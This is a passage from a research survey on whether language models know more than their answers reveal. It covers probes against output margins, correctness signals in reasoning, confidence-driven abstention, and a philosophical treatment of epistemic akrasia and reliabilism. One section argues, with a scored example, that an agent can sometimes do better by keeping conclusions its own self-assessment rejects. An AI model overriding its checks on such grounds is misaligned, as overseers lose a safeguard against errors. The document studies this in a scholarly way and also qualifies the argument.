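Two correct and four incorrect answers can be paired in eight ways, and K is the fraction of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. When answers are scored by the model's probability of generating them, "Volvo" ranks above three incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 0.375. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, so K is 1. However, K depends only on the order of the answers. The probe gives all six a probability below 0.5, so it would have rejected every one if used as a true-or-false classifier.

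### Answers that 1,000 samples never produced

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right one from a database if it was missing. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher average K than the best output-based score. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to K rising from 0.5 to 0.7. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best of the output-based scores, so the models were better at checking answers than at producing them.

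For 9% of the questions, the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Luck cannot explain many of these cases. The questions about spouses had more than 200 different candidate answers on average, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first.

These cases also limit what a probe can do in practice. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's ordinary answers. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the samples had always included the right answer.

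The comparison gives the probe an advantage, however, because it was trained on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the output-based scores had no training. The probe may also have learned to prefer names written in a standard form, because the correct training answers matched the database's wording exactly and the incorrect ones were sampled with unusually high randomness. The right answers that the researchers added by hand, on which the 9% figure depends, always have that form. Gekhman and colleagues do not report how well a classifier would do with only the text of the question and answer.

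### A model that always answers YES

Some information that seems hidden is present in the model's output scores and is lost only when software converts those scores into an answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, demonstrated this with Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion weights. They asked it 1,200 logic questions about whether a conclusion followed from given premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as reversing a "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

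A linear probe separated the valid conclusions from the others with an AUROC of 0.964, on logical structures absent from its training data. This looks like a clear case of hidden knowledge. But the model's answer depends on the difference between its output scores for two tokens:

m = score of YES − score of NO

The model answers YES if this margin is above 0. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions, and alone, with no training, it had an AUROC of 0.887. But it was above 0 for every conclusion, so the model answered YES to all of them.

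Six invented margins show how this can happen:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.9 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.3 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.0 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3.1 | YES (wrong) | YES (wrong) |
| Invalid | 2.4 | YES (wrong) | NO |
| Invalid | 1.9 | YES (wrong) | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. With the threshold at 0, the model gets three of the six conclusions right. Raising the threshold to 2.93 increases this to five of six without changing the order of the margins.

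The threshold offset is the distance from the threshold to the average margin, measured in standard deviations. It is 4.6 in this example, the same as Villuri and colleagues found for the real model. They chose a new threshold using 29 of their 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid, worked equally well. A single number cannot supply the logic needed to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, so the margins must already have contained that information.

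Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01 and accuracy rose to 82%, while the order of the margins stayed broadly similar. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew. Letting the small model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, more than any threshold could, which suggests that reasoning added new computation.

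Moving the threshold doesn't fix every failure. When the answer labels were arbitrary letters instead of words like YES and NO, the margins of larger models sometimes put nearly all the conclusions in the wrong order.

### The shrinking advantage of probes

Villuri and colleagues repeated the main test on two larger models from the same family:

| | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
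| Accuracy of the model's replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The largest model gave less accurate replies than the middle-sized one because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Using its margins instead of its replies avoids this problem.

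The probe's advantage over the margin fell from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. Part of this decline was unavoidable, because the margin already scored 0.980 in the largest model, leaving the probe at most 0.020 to gain. As a share of the possible improvement, the probe's advantage fell less steeply, from about two-thirds to about two-fifths.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

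When a model's answers reveal nothing about what is correct, Villuri and colleagues compare the margin with the probe to diagnose the failure:

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What could recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Informative | Informative | A different threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Informative | Access to hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither |

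Whether information is concealed matters for eliciting latent knowledge, because only concealed information requires a probe. The label "absent" is slightly too strong, since it means only that no linear probe found the information. On the logic questions, the diagnosis for the smallest model was mostly miscalibration, with a smaller share of concealment.

A probe can also succeed because false conclusions sound odd. When the researchers removed the premises, making the logic impossible to check, a probe still scored 0.817. For false conclusions made by swapping who did what to whom, it scored only 0.592 without the premises, compared with 0.915 with them. The probe was therefore relying partly, but not entirely, on how implausible the sentences sounded.

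The researchers designed a maze task to remove such cues completely. An ant starts at the origin and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", and the model must judge whether a claim about the ant's final position is true. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether the claim is true. A probe given only the claimed position scored exactly 0.500.

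Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a gap of about 0.12, which is larger than on the logic questions. Villuri and colleagues describe the concealed part as "real but thin", which fits their logic results better than this one. When a model has only partly worked out an answer, its output scores may omit much of what it has worked out.

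### When the visible answer is enough

The YES-or-NO format also prevents the answer itself from revealing whether it is right. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions. They then trained two kinds of classifier to predict which conclusions were correct, one from hidden states and the other from ten features of the visible text, including its length, format and completeness. For the model with four billion weights, the classifier using visible features had an AUROC of 0.947, and the one using hidden states had 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognise without examining the hidden states.

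The result also depended on how the answers were labelled. When the researchers marked an answer as correct if it contained the right keywords, the two classifiers performed about equally well, at 0.870 and 0.856. But longer and more complete answers contain more keywords, so any classifier that detects the form of an answer will predict these labels. The first comparison instead used labels from two other language models.

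The hidden states may still have contained more information, but this setting cannot show it. Kirin (2026) had the same difficulty in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, which controlled for the question by comparing two attempts at the same logic problem. Given the start of each attempt, a probe scored the successful one higher in 74% of pairs, but a language model trained on the same visible text did about as well.

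### How far the two studies conflict

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. This holds for their logic questions, but a threshold offset cannot explain the 40% gap in factual knowledge. K compares answers to the same question, and adding 4.6 to every score would leave their order unchanged. (Rounding is a minor exception. If an offset pushes many P(True) scores close to 1, some may become equal, and K counts ties as failures.)

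P(True) is also very close to the output margin, since it compares the model's scores for two possible verdicts. Gekhman and colleagues therefore already included this baseline, and the gap they report is measured against it. The stronger objection to their result is that they did not control for the text of the answers. Their answers are short names, so completeness should matter less than it did for written conclusions, but the form of a name could still help a probe identify correct answers.

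A model may favour common names whatever the question, and an offset like this, which differs between answers, could change K. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested something similar on factual questions in eight models with up to eight billion weights. In about 67% to 82% of failures, the wrong token already had an advantage in the model's average final state, and this advantage was linked to how common the token is. But removing the direction associated with frequency recovered the right token in at most 5.4% of failures, so a simple correction of the outputs helps much less here than it did for logic.

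Their results also suggest that some right answers are present internally. A trained probe could pick out the first token of the right answer from similar alternatives in 27% to 31% of failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a probe trained on random labels. However, only 10% to 16% of failures passed this test under all three methods they tried. The answers that appear to be present therefore depend heavily on the method used to look for them.

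The share of right answers that a model holds internally but does not give can also be large in logic. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, asked models to label statements as true, false or unknown. Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 problems that used unfamiliar vocabulary. In one case where the right answer was "true", its scores were −5.89 for "true" and −3.49 for "unknown". Adding a constant of 3.25 to every "true" score raised the "true" score in this case to −2.64 and corrected the answer. With one such constant for "true" and another for "false", both chosen without using the right answers, accuracy rose from 33% to 60%. A probe reached 83%. The probe was trained on labelled problems and the correction was not, but the remaining gap of 23 percentage points is still large.

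On multiple-choice tests, the size of the gap depends on the task. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) compared probes with two models' own answers. On tests of factual knowledge, the probes scored at most 3.4 percentage points higher, and often no higher at all. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, they scored about 20 points higher. The gains on factual tests may be small partly because the right answer is among the options, so the model only has to recognise it.

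Some of the larger gains may again come from correcting an offset. On a test of social bias, "undetermined" was the right choice for about half of the questions, but Llama 3.1 8B chose it only 13% to 27% of the time. A probe trained on the same test could do better than the model just by learning how often that option is correct.

### Answers that appear under other conditions

The 1,000 failed attempts all used one prompt, with no reasoning beforehand. Larger models often produce a fact under some conditions and not others. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the text that originally came before it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts when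 asked directly. When models designed for reasoning were allowed to think first, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

The definitions account for part of this gap. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but it counted as recalled only if the model correctly answered all four versions of a question, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. Even so, the results suggest that models may often be able to express seemingly hidden knowledge, but only in the right context.

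*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that models can store answers they do not give. On simple factual questions, reasoning helped three models reach right answers that they rarely or never gave without it, even in 100 attempts. Replacing the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times still raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on one set of questions from 20.6% to 26.2%. Some of the benefit therefore comes from extra computation alone, although recalling related facts helped more.

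### The controls a claim now needs

To show that a model knows answers it does not give, a probe has to outperform the best classifier based on the model's outputs, including one that uses the output margin corrected for any constant offset. Researchers should also train the output-based classifier on the same labelled examples as the probe. Otherwise, the probe's advantage could come from its training rather than from the hidden states.

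The next comparison is with a classifier that sees only the question and the proposed answer. The classifier should be too small to know the facts, because otherwise it may succeed by knowing the right answers. The labels should not depend on the form of the answer, and the alternative answers should be similar in length and wording, as the claimed positions are in the maze task.

Another model's hidden states are a good control for testing claims that a model has private information about whether it will succeed. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict one model's correctness from its own hidden states or another model's, with only the question as input. A model's own states gave no general advantage. They gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, but none on mathematics. Features of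 the prompt are another useful baseline. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness over this baseline by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise.

The most direct test of the 40% gap would be to repeat the ranking experiment with these controls. Researchers could train one classifier on the three output-based scores and another on the text alone, using the same 2,000 questions as the probe. They could also rewrite the wrong answers in the database's style, so that the right answer can't be identified by its standard form of name. If the probe still ranked unsampled answers first as often, the case for hidden factual knowledge would be much stronger.

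## Whether a model uses its own signals of correctness

A model may have an internal signal that its answer is probably wrong and still give the answer without hedging or rechecking it. To find out whether the model uses this signal, researchers have to link it to the model's behavior, such as stopping, rechecking or declining to answer.

### Confidence as a by-product of recall

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models could judge with some reliability whether their own answers were true. One of their methods was P(True), which Gekhman and colleagues later used. For another, P(IK) ("probability that I know"), they trained a classifier on the hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly.

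Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, studied where the P(IK) signal comes from in eight open models with 2 to 13 billion weights. They erased the name from questions such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" and then restored one hidden state at a time. In most cases, the hidden states that restored the right answer also restored the probe's confidence. Questions that contain their own answer were an exception. For "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the hidden state at "Google" made the right answer less probable but the probe more confident.

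Teplica and colleagues conclude that confidence about facts comes mainly from the recall process, not from separate reasoning about uncertainty. However, this analysis left out confidently wrong answers, where confidence and correctness differ most. The result also does not show that the model uses the signal, because the researchers added the probe and its output does not feed back into the model.

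### Stopping when a probe is confident

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before giving a final answer, and along the way they often reach an answer and then check it or try another approach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether hidden states indicate which intermediate answers are correct. They divided each chain of thought at words like "wait" and "alternatively", had another model grade the answer in each part, and trained a probe on each part's last hidden state.

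The probes' AUROC was mostly above 0.7 across six open models, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The probes transferred well within mathematics but poorly beyond it. For one eight-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on school word problems scored 0.80 on harder mathematics but only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to cut that model's reasoning short, accepting the first intermediate answer that the probe scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote about 24% fewer tokens and got 88.2% of the problems right, compared with 88.6% when it reasoned to the end. With a threshold of 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens and was as accurate as when it reasoned to the end. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for a probe-based rule that used about as many tokens.

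The researchers reason that a model making full use of this information would stop once its answer was very likely to be right. The model continues, so they conclude that it encodes whether its answer is correct but does not fully use that information.

This inference assumes that a model would use the signal to stop. The model in the experiment learned to reason by imitating text from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and imitation training does not reward using fewer tokens. The model could recheck an answer that its hidden states indicate is probably right, and still use that signal to decide which answer to report. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, which would require changing the signal and observing what the model does next.

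*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that in 42.4% of cases where a confidence-based rule stopped a model at a wrong answer, the model would have corrected itself if allowed to continue. However, *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models sometimes abandon a correct answer, and that some chains of thought switch repeatedly between right and wrong answers.

A stopping rule can work without detecting correctness. *DyCon* (2026) trained a small network on hidden states to find the step at which a model first reaches the right answer. The network saved many tokens, but it had often learned to recognise phrases such as "Final answer". *Prune to Probe* (2026) stops a model when small interventions no longer change its decision. The paper warns against using this rule to verify answers, because a wrong decision can be as stable as a right one.

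### Error signals that do not repair errors

Other researchers have changed the signal. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's written solution to a mathematics problem would end in a wrong answer. The AUROC was 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B on new problems and between 0.72 and 0.85 for four other models. The Qwen model's stated confidence was nearly the same for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87).

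Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the answers of two Qwen models. Subtracting the probe's error direction from the hidden states changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Asking the model to revise the solutions that the probe flagged didn't help. Blending in hidden states from a correct solution made the output incoherent, and at one blending strength the smaller model's accuracy fell to zero. They call the signal "diagnostic, not causal".

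They also had the probe choose among 12 attempts at the same problem. For the smaller model, its choices were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random choice and 75% for the most common answer. At least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems. The probe had scored 0.95 across problems but helped little in choosing between attempts at the same one, which suggests that it was largely detecting how hard the problem was. Kirin similarly found that, early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to a prediction that already accounted for the question's difficulty.

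In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only three million weights on a puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. The puzzle gave them more control over what counts as being on the right track, because a program can check at each step whether the target is still reachable from the numbers left. The model can write "BACK" to undo a move. By the end of a solution, probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be right. The researchers looked for directions in three ways, including directly optimising one to make correct answers more likely, but none of the directions consistently improved the model's reasoning.

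These failures are weaker evidence against a model using its error signal than they appear. The signal could lead the model to check its work or express doubt without containing the information needed to find the right answer. The incoherent output mainly shows that the blending was too crude to reveal what the signal does.

### A check that the model relies on

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, found a signal that the model does use. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on CountDown, a simpler version of the number puzzle, rewarding it for correct answers in the right format. The trained model always writes its attempts in the same way, ending each with a verdict. Given 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, it writes "40 + 14 - 20 = 54 - 20 = 34 (not 28)" and continues until it reaches "40 * 14 / 20 = 560 /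 20 = 28 (this works)". This consistency let the researchers examine the hidden state just before each verdict.

Each attention step has several heads that work in parallel. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt when the model reached a correct result. Most of these were in the first half of the network. In the second half, some neurons raised the scores of words like "success" after a correct attempt, and others raised the scores of words like "failed" after an incorrect one.

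Lee and colleagues tested these parts on 300 problems that the model had solved. When they switched off the success neurons, the model became less certain but still tended to write "this works". When they switched off the 33 heads, it almost always rejected the correct solution and continued searching. Switching off just three of these heads had nearly the same effect and made most of the success neurons much less active. Removing randomly chosen heads did far less, so the information from these particular heads affects both the verdict and whether the search ends.

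The check seems to compare the model's written result with the target. If so, it would probably also accept a miscalculation that happened to give 28, because it doesn't redo the arithmetic. The researchers point out that most reasoning problems don't state the answer in advance, so a model would have to check its work against what it has learned.

The researchers also don't claim to have found the whole circuit. In a more general reasoning model with 14 billion weights, they switched off 351 of 1,920 attention heads. The model usually rejected the correct solution at first, but then wrote "Wait" and accepted it, so some other part of the network could evidently still make the comparison.

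### Confidence and the decision to abstain

The clearest way for a model to use a correctness signal on factual questions would be to decline to answer when the signal is weak. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this in four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026).

In phase 1, models answered 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with four options and no way to decline. The researchers adjusted each model's probabilities to match its accuracy on other questions, then took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 637 right.

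Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain, with a warning that some questions might have no correct answer (in fact, they all had one). GPT-4o now gave 300 right answers and 134 wrong ones, and abstained on the other 566 questions. The researchers modelled its decisions as

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C · confidence + β_D · difficulty)

where σ is the function used in logistic probes and difficulty is measured from repeated runs. Confidence from phase 1 was by far the best predictor. Its effect was about ten times as large as those of difficulty, the topic and wording of the question, or how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Abstaining improved its accuracy only modestly, however, from 63.7% to 69.1% of the questions it answered.

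Phase 3 tested whether confidence causally affects abstention in the open model Gemma 3 27B. The researchers took questions that Gemma had answered correctly and separated those where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining from those where the preference was slight. They used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as a confidence direction. Without steering, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

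A mediation analysis then estimated how steering had this effect. It might shift confidence from abstaining to the answers, or it might change the policy by which a given level of confidence leads to abstention. The share attributed to confidence is

share through confidence = (a · b) / c = (−0.55) / (−0.82) ≈ 67%

where a is the effect of steering on confidence, b is the effect of confidence on the log-odds of abstaining, and c is the total effect of steering. The share attributed to policy was 26%.

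The 67% is less informative than it looks because the shift in confidence, as the analysis defines it, almost determines whether Gemma abstains. The shift is the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining, and Gemma always picks the most probable option. The direction also came from comparing how strongly Gemma preferred answering to abstaining, so it may represent readiness to answer more than an estimate of being right. The steering result is strong evidence that an internal state controls abstention, but weaker evidence that this state represents correctness.

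In phase 4, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. For GPT-4o, the threshold and the confidence measured in phase 1 had similarly large effects on abstention. Leaving aside a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percentage points. At 80% confidence, T is about 46%, so GPT-4o abstained half the time even though its confidence was far above the threshold it had been given. Gemma mostly ignored the original instruction, and the researchers had to try 20 rewordings to find one that worked well.

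Gemma's internal signal was also only loosely related to correctness. A probe applied just before the model answered predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of at most 0.59, and the model's adjusted probabilities reached 0.62. Kumaran and colleagues therefore conclude that abstention depends on internal confidence, not on privileged access to whether the answer is correct.

### What stated confidence is good for

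Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to say in words how confident they were. These ratings helped predict when the models would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for answer probabilities, but they distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did.

In a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked for the verbal rating before mentioning that the model could withdraw its answer. Across eight combinations of model and question set, the ratings predicted whether the model would keep its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher.

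A gap like this could arise even if the ratings contained only information about correctness. For example, if a model withdraws every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings will predict its decisions perfectly, even if they predict correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the model's decisions but was close to chance at predicting correctness, which suggests that stated confidence partly measures how ready the model is to stand by an answer.

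Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that stated confidence often fails to guide abstention at all. They gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only if

confidence ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

so a penalty of 1 requires 50% confidence, and a penalty of 100 requires 99%. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the models' stated confidence and their rate of abstention hardly changed. They continued to answer almost every question, even when told to use their confidence to decide.

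Wang and colleagues infer that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but do not act on it. Their evidence is that applying the formula to the models' stated confidence greatly improved scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. At high penalties, however, the improved scores were all still below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining. The improvement therefore shows that the models should have abstained more often, but not that their stated confidence was a good guide to when. On these questions, Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89% but was right far less often.

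The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Kumaran and colleagues gave models either a strong hint to abstain or an explicit threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to work out a threshold from the penalty. A model may be able to use its confidence to follow an explicit rule but not to choose a sensible rule for itself. Kumaran and colleagues also excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Wang and colleagues' models all date from before 2026, so newer ones may respond to penalties better.

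### Information contained, used and available

In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, the philosopher Eno Agolli (2026) offers three categories that help describe these differences. The first is information that a system merely contains, which an observer could decode. The second is information that the system uses to reach and keep its conclusions. The third is information available to self-assessment, which affects the system's judgements about whether its conclusions are justified.

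Zhang and colleagues' probes show that a model contains information about its intermediate answers, and the heads in CountDown carry information that the model uses. It is harder to establish that information is available for a model to report. Agolli cites an experiment in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic injected representations of known concepts into models' internal states and then asked the models about those states. Even under the best conditions, the models succeeded in only about 20% of trials.

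A system may be right to keep a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects if it can use information that its self-assessment cannot. Agolli imagines an agent that inspects some software and soundly infers that an attacker could exploit it. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually flawed, but doesn't identify a mistake. The agent's self-assessment accepts the warning, but the agent still believes its conclusion. Philosophers use the term epistemic akrasia for believing something while judging that the belief is unjustified.

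An obvious remedy is a veto, where the agent drops any conclusion its self-assessment rejects. To show how a veto can do harm, Agolli considers 1,000 conclusions that the self-assessment rejects, 100 from sound reasoning and 900 from defective reasoning. The agent gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses a point for keeping a defective one, and scores nothing for dropping either. It scores 0 if it drops them all and −800 if it keeps them all.

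Now suppose that an internal signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the defective ones, and that the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. It keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 defective ones, for a score of 50. Its self-assessment cannot read this signal but has a cue of its own, such as the result of a fallible check:

| Internal signal | Self-assessment's cue | Sound | Defective | Agent | Self-assessment |
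|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | Drops | Approves |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | Drops | Rejects |

The agent's self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but letting it veto conclusions would lower the score from 50 to 37. The veto would change the outcome only for the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps and the self-assessment rejects, and 57 of those are sound. The rejections still help to locate errors, since the other 44 are defective, compared with one of the 39 kept conclusions that the self-assessment approves. The agent does best to keep the disputed conclusions but verify them before reporting them.

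The example depends on a very good signal. Keeping the conclusions that have the signal beats dropping them all only if the signal is more than nine times as likely in sound cases as in defective ones, because defective cases are nine times as common. Agolli's signal is 19 times as likely in sound cases. If it were instead present in 80% of sound cases and 20% of defective ones, the agent would keep 80 sound conclusions and 180 defective ones and score −100. A signal as weak as the one in Gemma would probably not justify overriding a reliable warning.

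### Evidence that would justify keeping a rejected conclusion

The conflict alone does not show whether the agent or its self-assessment is right. In another of Agolli's examples, an auditing agent sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps the conclusion anyway. Training an agent to agree with its self-assessment would not reliably fix this, because the self-assessment could learn to approve whatever the agent concludes.

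Agolli proposes measuring how well the signal separates sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions that the self-assessment rejects. The test cases should include true conclusions reached by bad reasoning and false conclusions reached by good reasoning from misleading information, because without them a signal that tracks only whether the conclusion is true could pass. Agolli acknowledges that no study has yet measured a signal of sound reasoning in this sense.

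A further experiment would test whether the agent's decision and its self-assessment depend on different information. If they do, changing the internal signal while holding the warning fixed should change whether the agent keeps its conclusion, but not its self-assessment. Changing the evaluator's record while holding a strong signal fixed should change only the self-assessment. Steering Gemma's confidence changed whether it answered, but a test of Agolli's proposal would also have to show that the model's judgement of its own answer stayed the same.

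## Which process, and over which cases: the generality problem for reliabilism

Suppose LLaMA-3-8B correctly names the mother of a famous singer. If this answer counts as a belief, a process reliabilist will judge it by how often the process behind it produces true answers. But only a repeatable type of process has a success rate, and the single computation that produced this answer belongs to many types.

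In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) turned this problem into an objection to the whole theory. In the example of Smith and the maple tree, the process that formed Smith's belief belongs to many types. Some, such as using eyesight and recognising a maple by its leaves, are fairly reliable. But Smith is looking through a window pane, so he is also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which usually goes wrong because most solid obstructions are not transparent. Until reliabilists say which type's reliability matters, their theory does not imply whether Smith's belief is justified.

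### One answer, three success rates

The recall experiment by Cheang and colleagues provides figures for a similar case. LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 queries correctly, but it did far better on people whose Wikipedia pages get many views. A correct answer belongs to at least three types, which have very different success rates:

| Type of process | If the person is among the most viewed | If the person is among the least viewed |
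|---|---|---|
| Answering any of the 12,293 queries | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Answering queries about people in the same popularity group | 52% | 5% |
| Answering this exact prompt | 100% | 100% |

The 100% in the last row comes from the experiment's settings. The model always chose its most probable next token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. A type that contains only one prompt is therefore perfectly reliable if the answer is right and perfectly unreliable if it is wrong. Goldman worried about types so narrow that they have only one instance. Here the process can be repeated any number of times, but its success rate still depends only on whether that one answer is true.

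The figure in the first row has the opposite fault, because it averages over a tenfold difference between famous and obscure people. It also depends on the researchers' choice of questions. They asked only about parents, spouses and birth dates, leaving out relations such as country of citizenship, which a model can often guess from superficial patterns. Including citizenship would probably have raised the overall rate without making the model any better at naming a singer's mother.

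The middle row looks more relevant to the singer, but someone still chose to divide people into three groups. With ten groups, the most famous one would probably have a success rate well above 52%.

Defining the process type by its mechanism, for example as recall that relies heavily on what the model has learned about the person, might seem less arbitrary. But we can't calculate the success rate of this kind of recall from the published counts, because Cheang and colleagues applied their threshold for dependence on the person's name only to wrong answers. The threshold is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it and would not count as successes of this kind of recall.

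### What a solution has to do

A reliabilist could decide case by case whether a belief seems justified, and then pick a process type with a matching success rate. Conee and Feldman compare this to explaining horse races by saying that the winner is always a horse of "the suitable type". They therefore ask for a general rule for picking types, and the success rates of the types it picks must match how well justified the beliefs are.

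The rule also has to let reliability explain which beliefs are justified. Someone could propose just two process types, forming beliefs on adequate evidence and forming them on inadequate evidence. This might classify beliefs very well, but the theory would then explain justification by evidence rather than by reliability.

Everyday categories of process are too broad, because they group justified beliefs with unjustified ones. A quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. The same is true of habits. Someone who always judges the theme of a philosophy article from its last paragraph is justified only when that paragraph states the theme clearly. Grouping beliefs by how specific they are doesn't help either, because most people can recognise a giraffe but easily confuse crocodiles with alligators, even though the judgements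 are equally specific.

Scientific categories are more precise, but a single event usually falls under several. Recognising a face is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process, and each could appear in a scientific law. Conee and Feldman thought the prospects for a solution were "worse than bleak".

### Algorithms and parameters

Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, replies that psychologists already have a way of deciding when two processes are the same. They treat recognising a written word from memory and sounding it out letter by letter as different processes, although both turn print into speech, because the two use different algorithms, or step-by-step procedures for getting from input to output.

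Several algorithms can compute the same function. For example, a person can multiply 6 by 4 by looking up the answer in a table or by adding 6 four times. For larger numbers, they can use the method taught in schools, multiplying digit by digit and adding the results. These are three different processes even if they always give the same answer.

The algorithm alone is not enough, because a drunk person may reason by the same steps as a sober one and make more mistakes. Lyons therefore adds parameters, which are general psychological variables that affect processing across a wide range of inputs. Examples are attention, mood, the contrast of an image on the retina and the strength of a feeling of knowing. Two episodes belong to the same type if

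algorithm(episode 1) = algorithm(episode 2), and every parameter has the same value in both

A parameter does not have to affect reliability. When someone multiplies by repeated addition, the size of the numbers affects how long the calculation takes, so size is a parameter even if the answer is always right. Reliabilists therefore can't choose parameters just to get the success rate they want.

Lyons sets aside the related problems of which environments count and how far back in time a process goes. Both also arise for networks. The process behind an answer could begin with the prompt or include the training that stored the fact.

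### Whether circuits can supply the types

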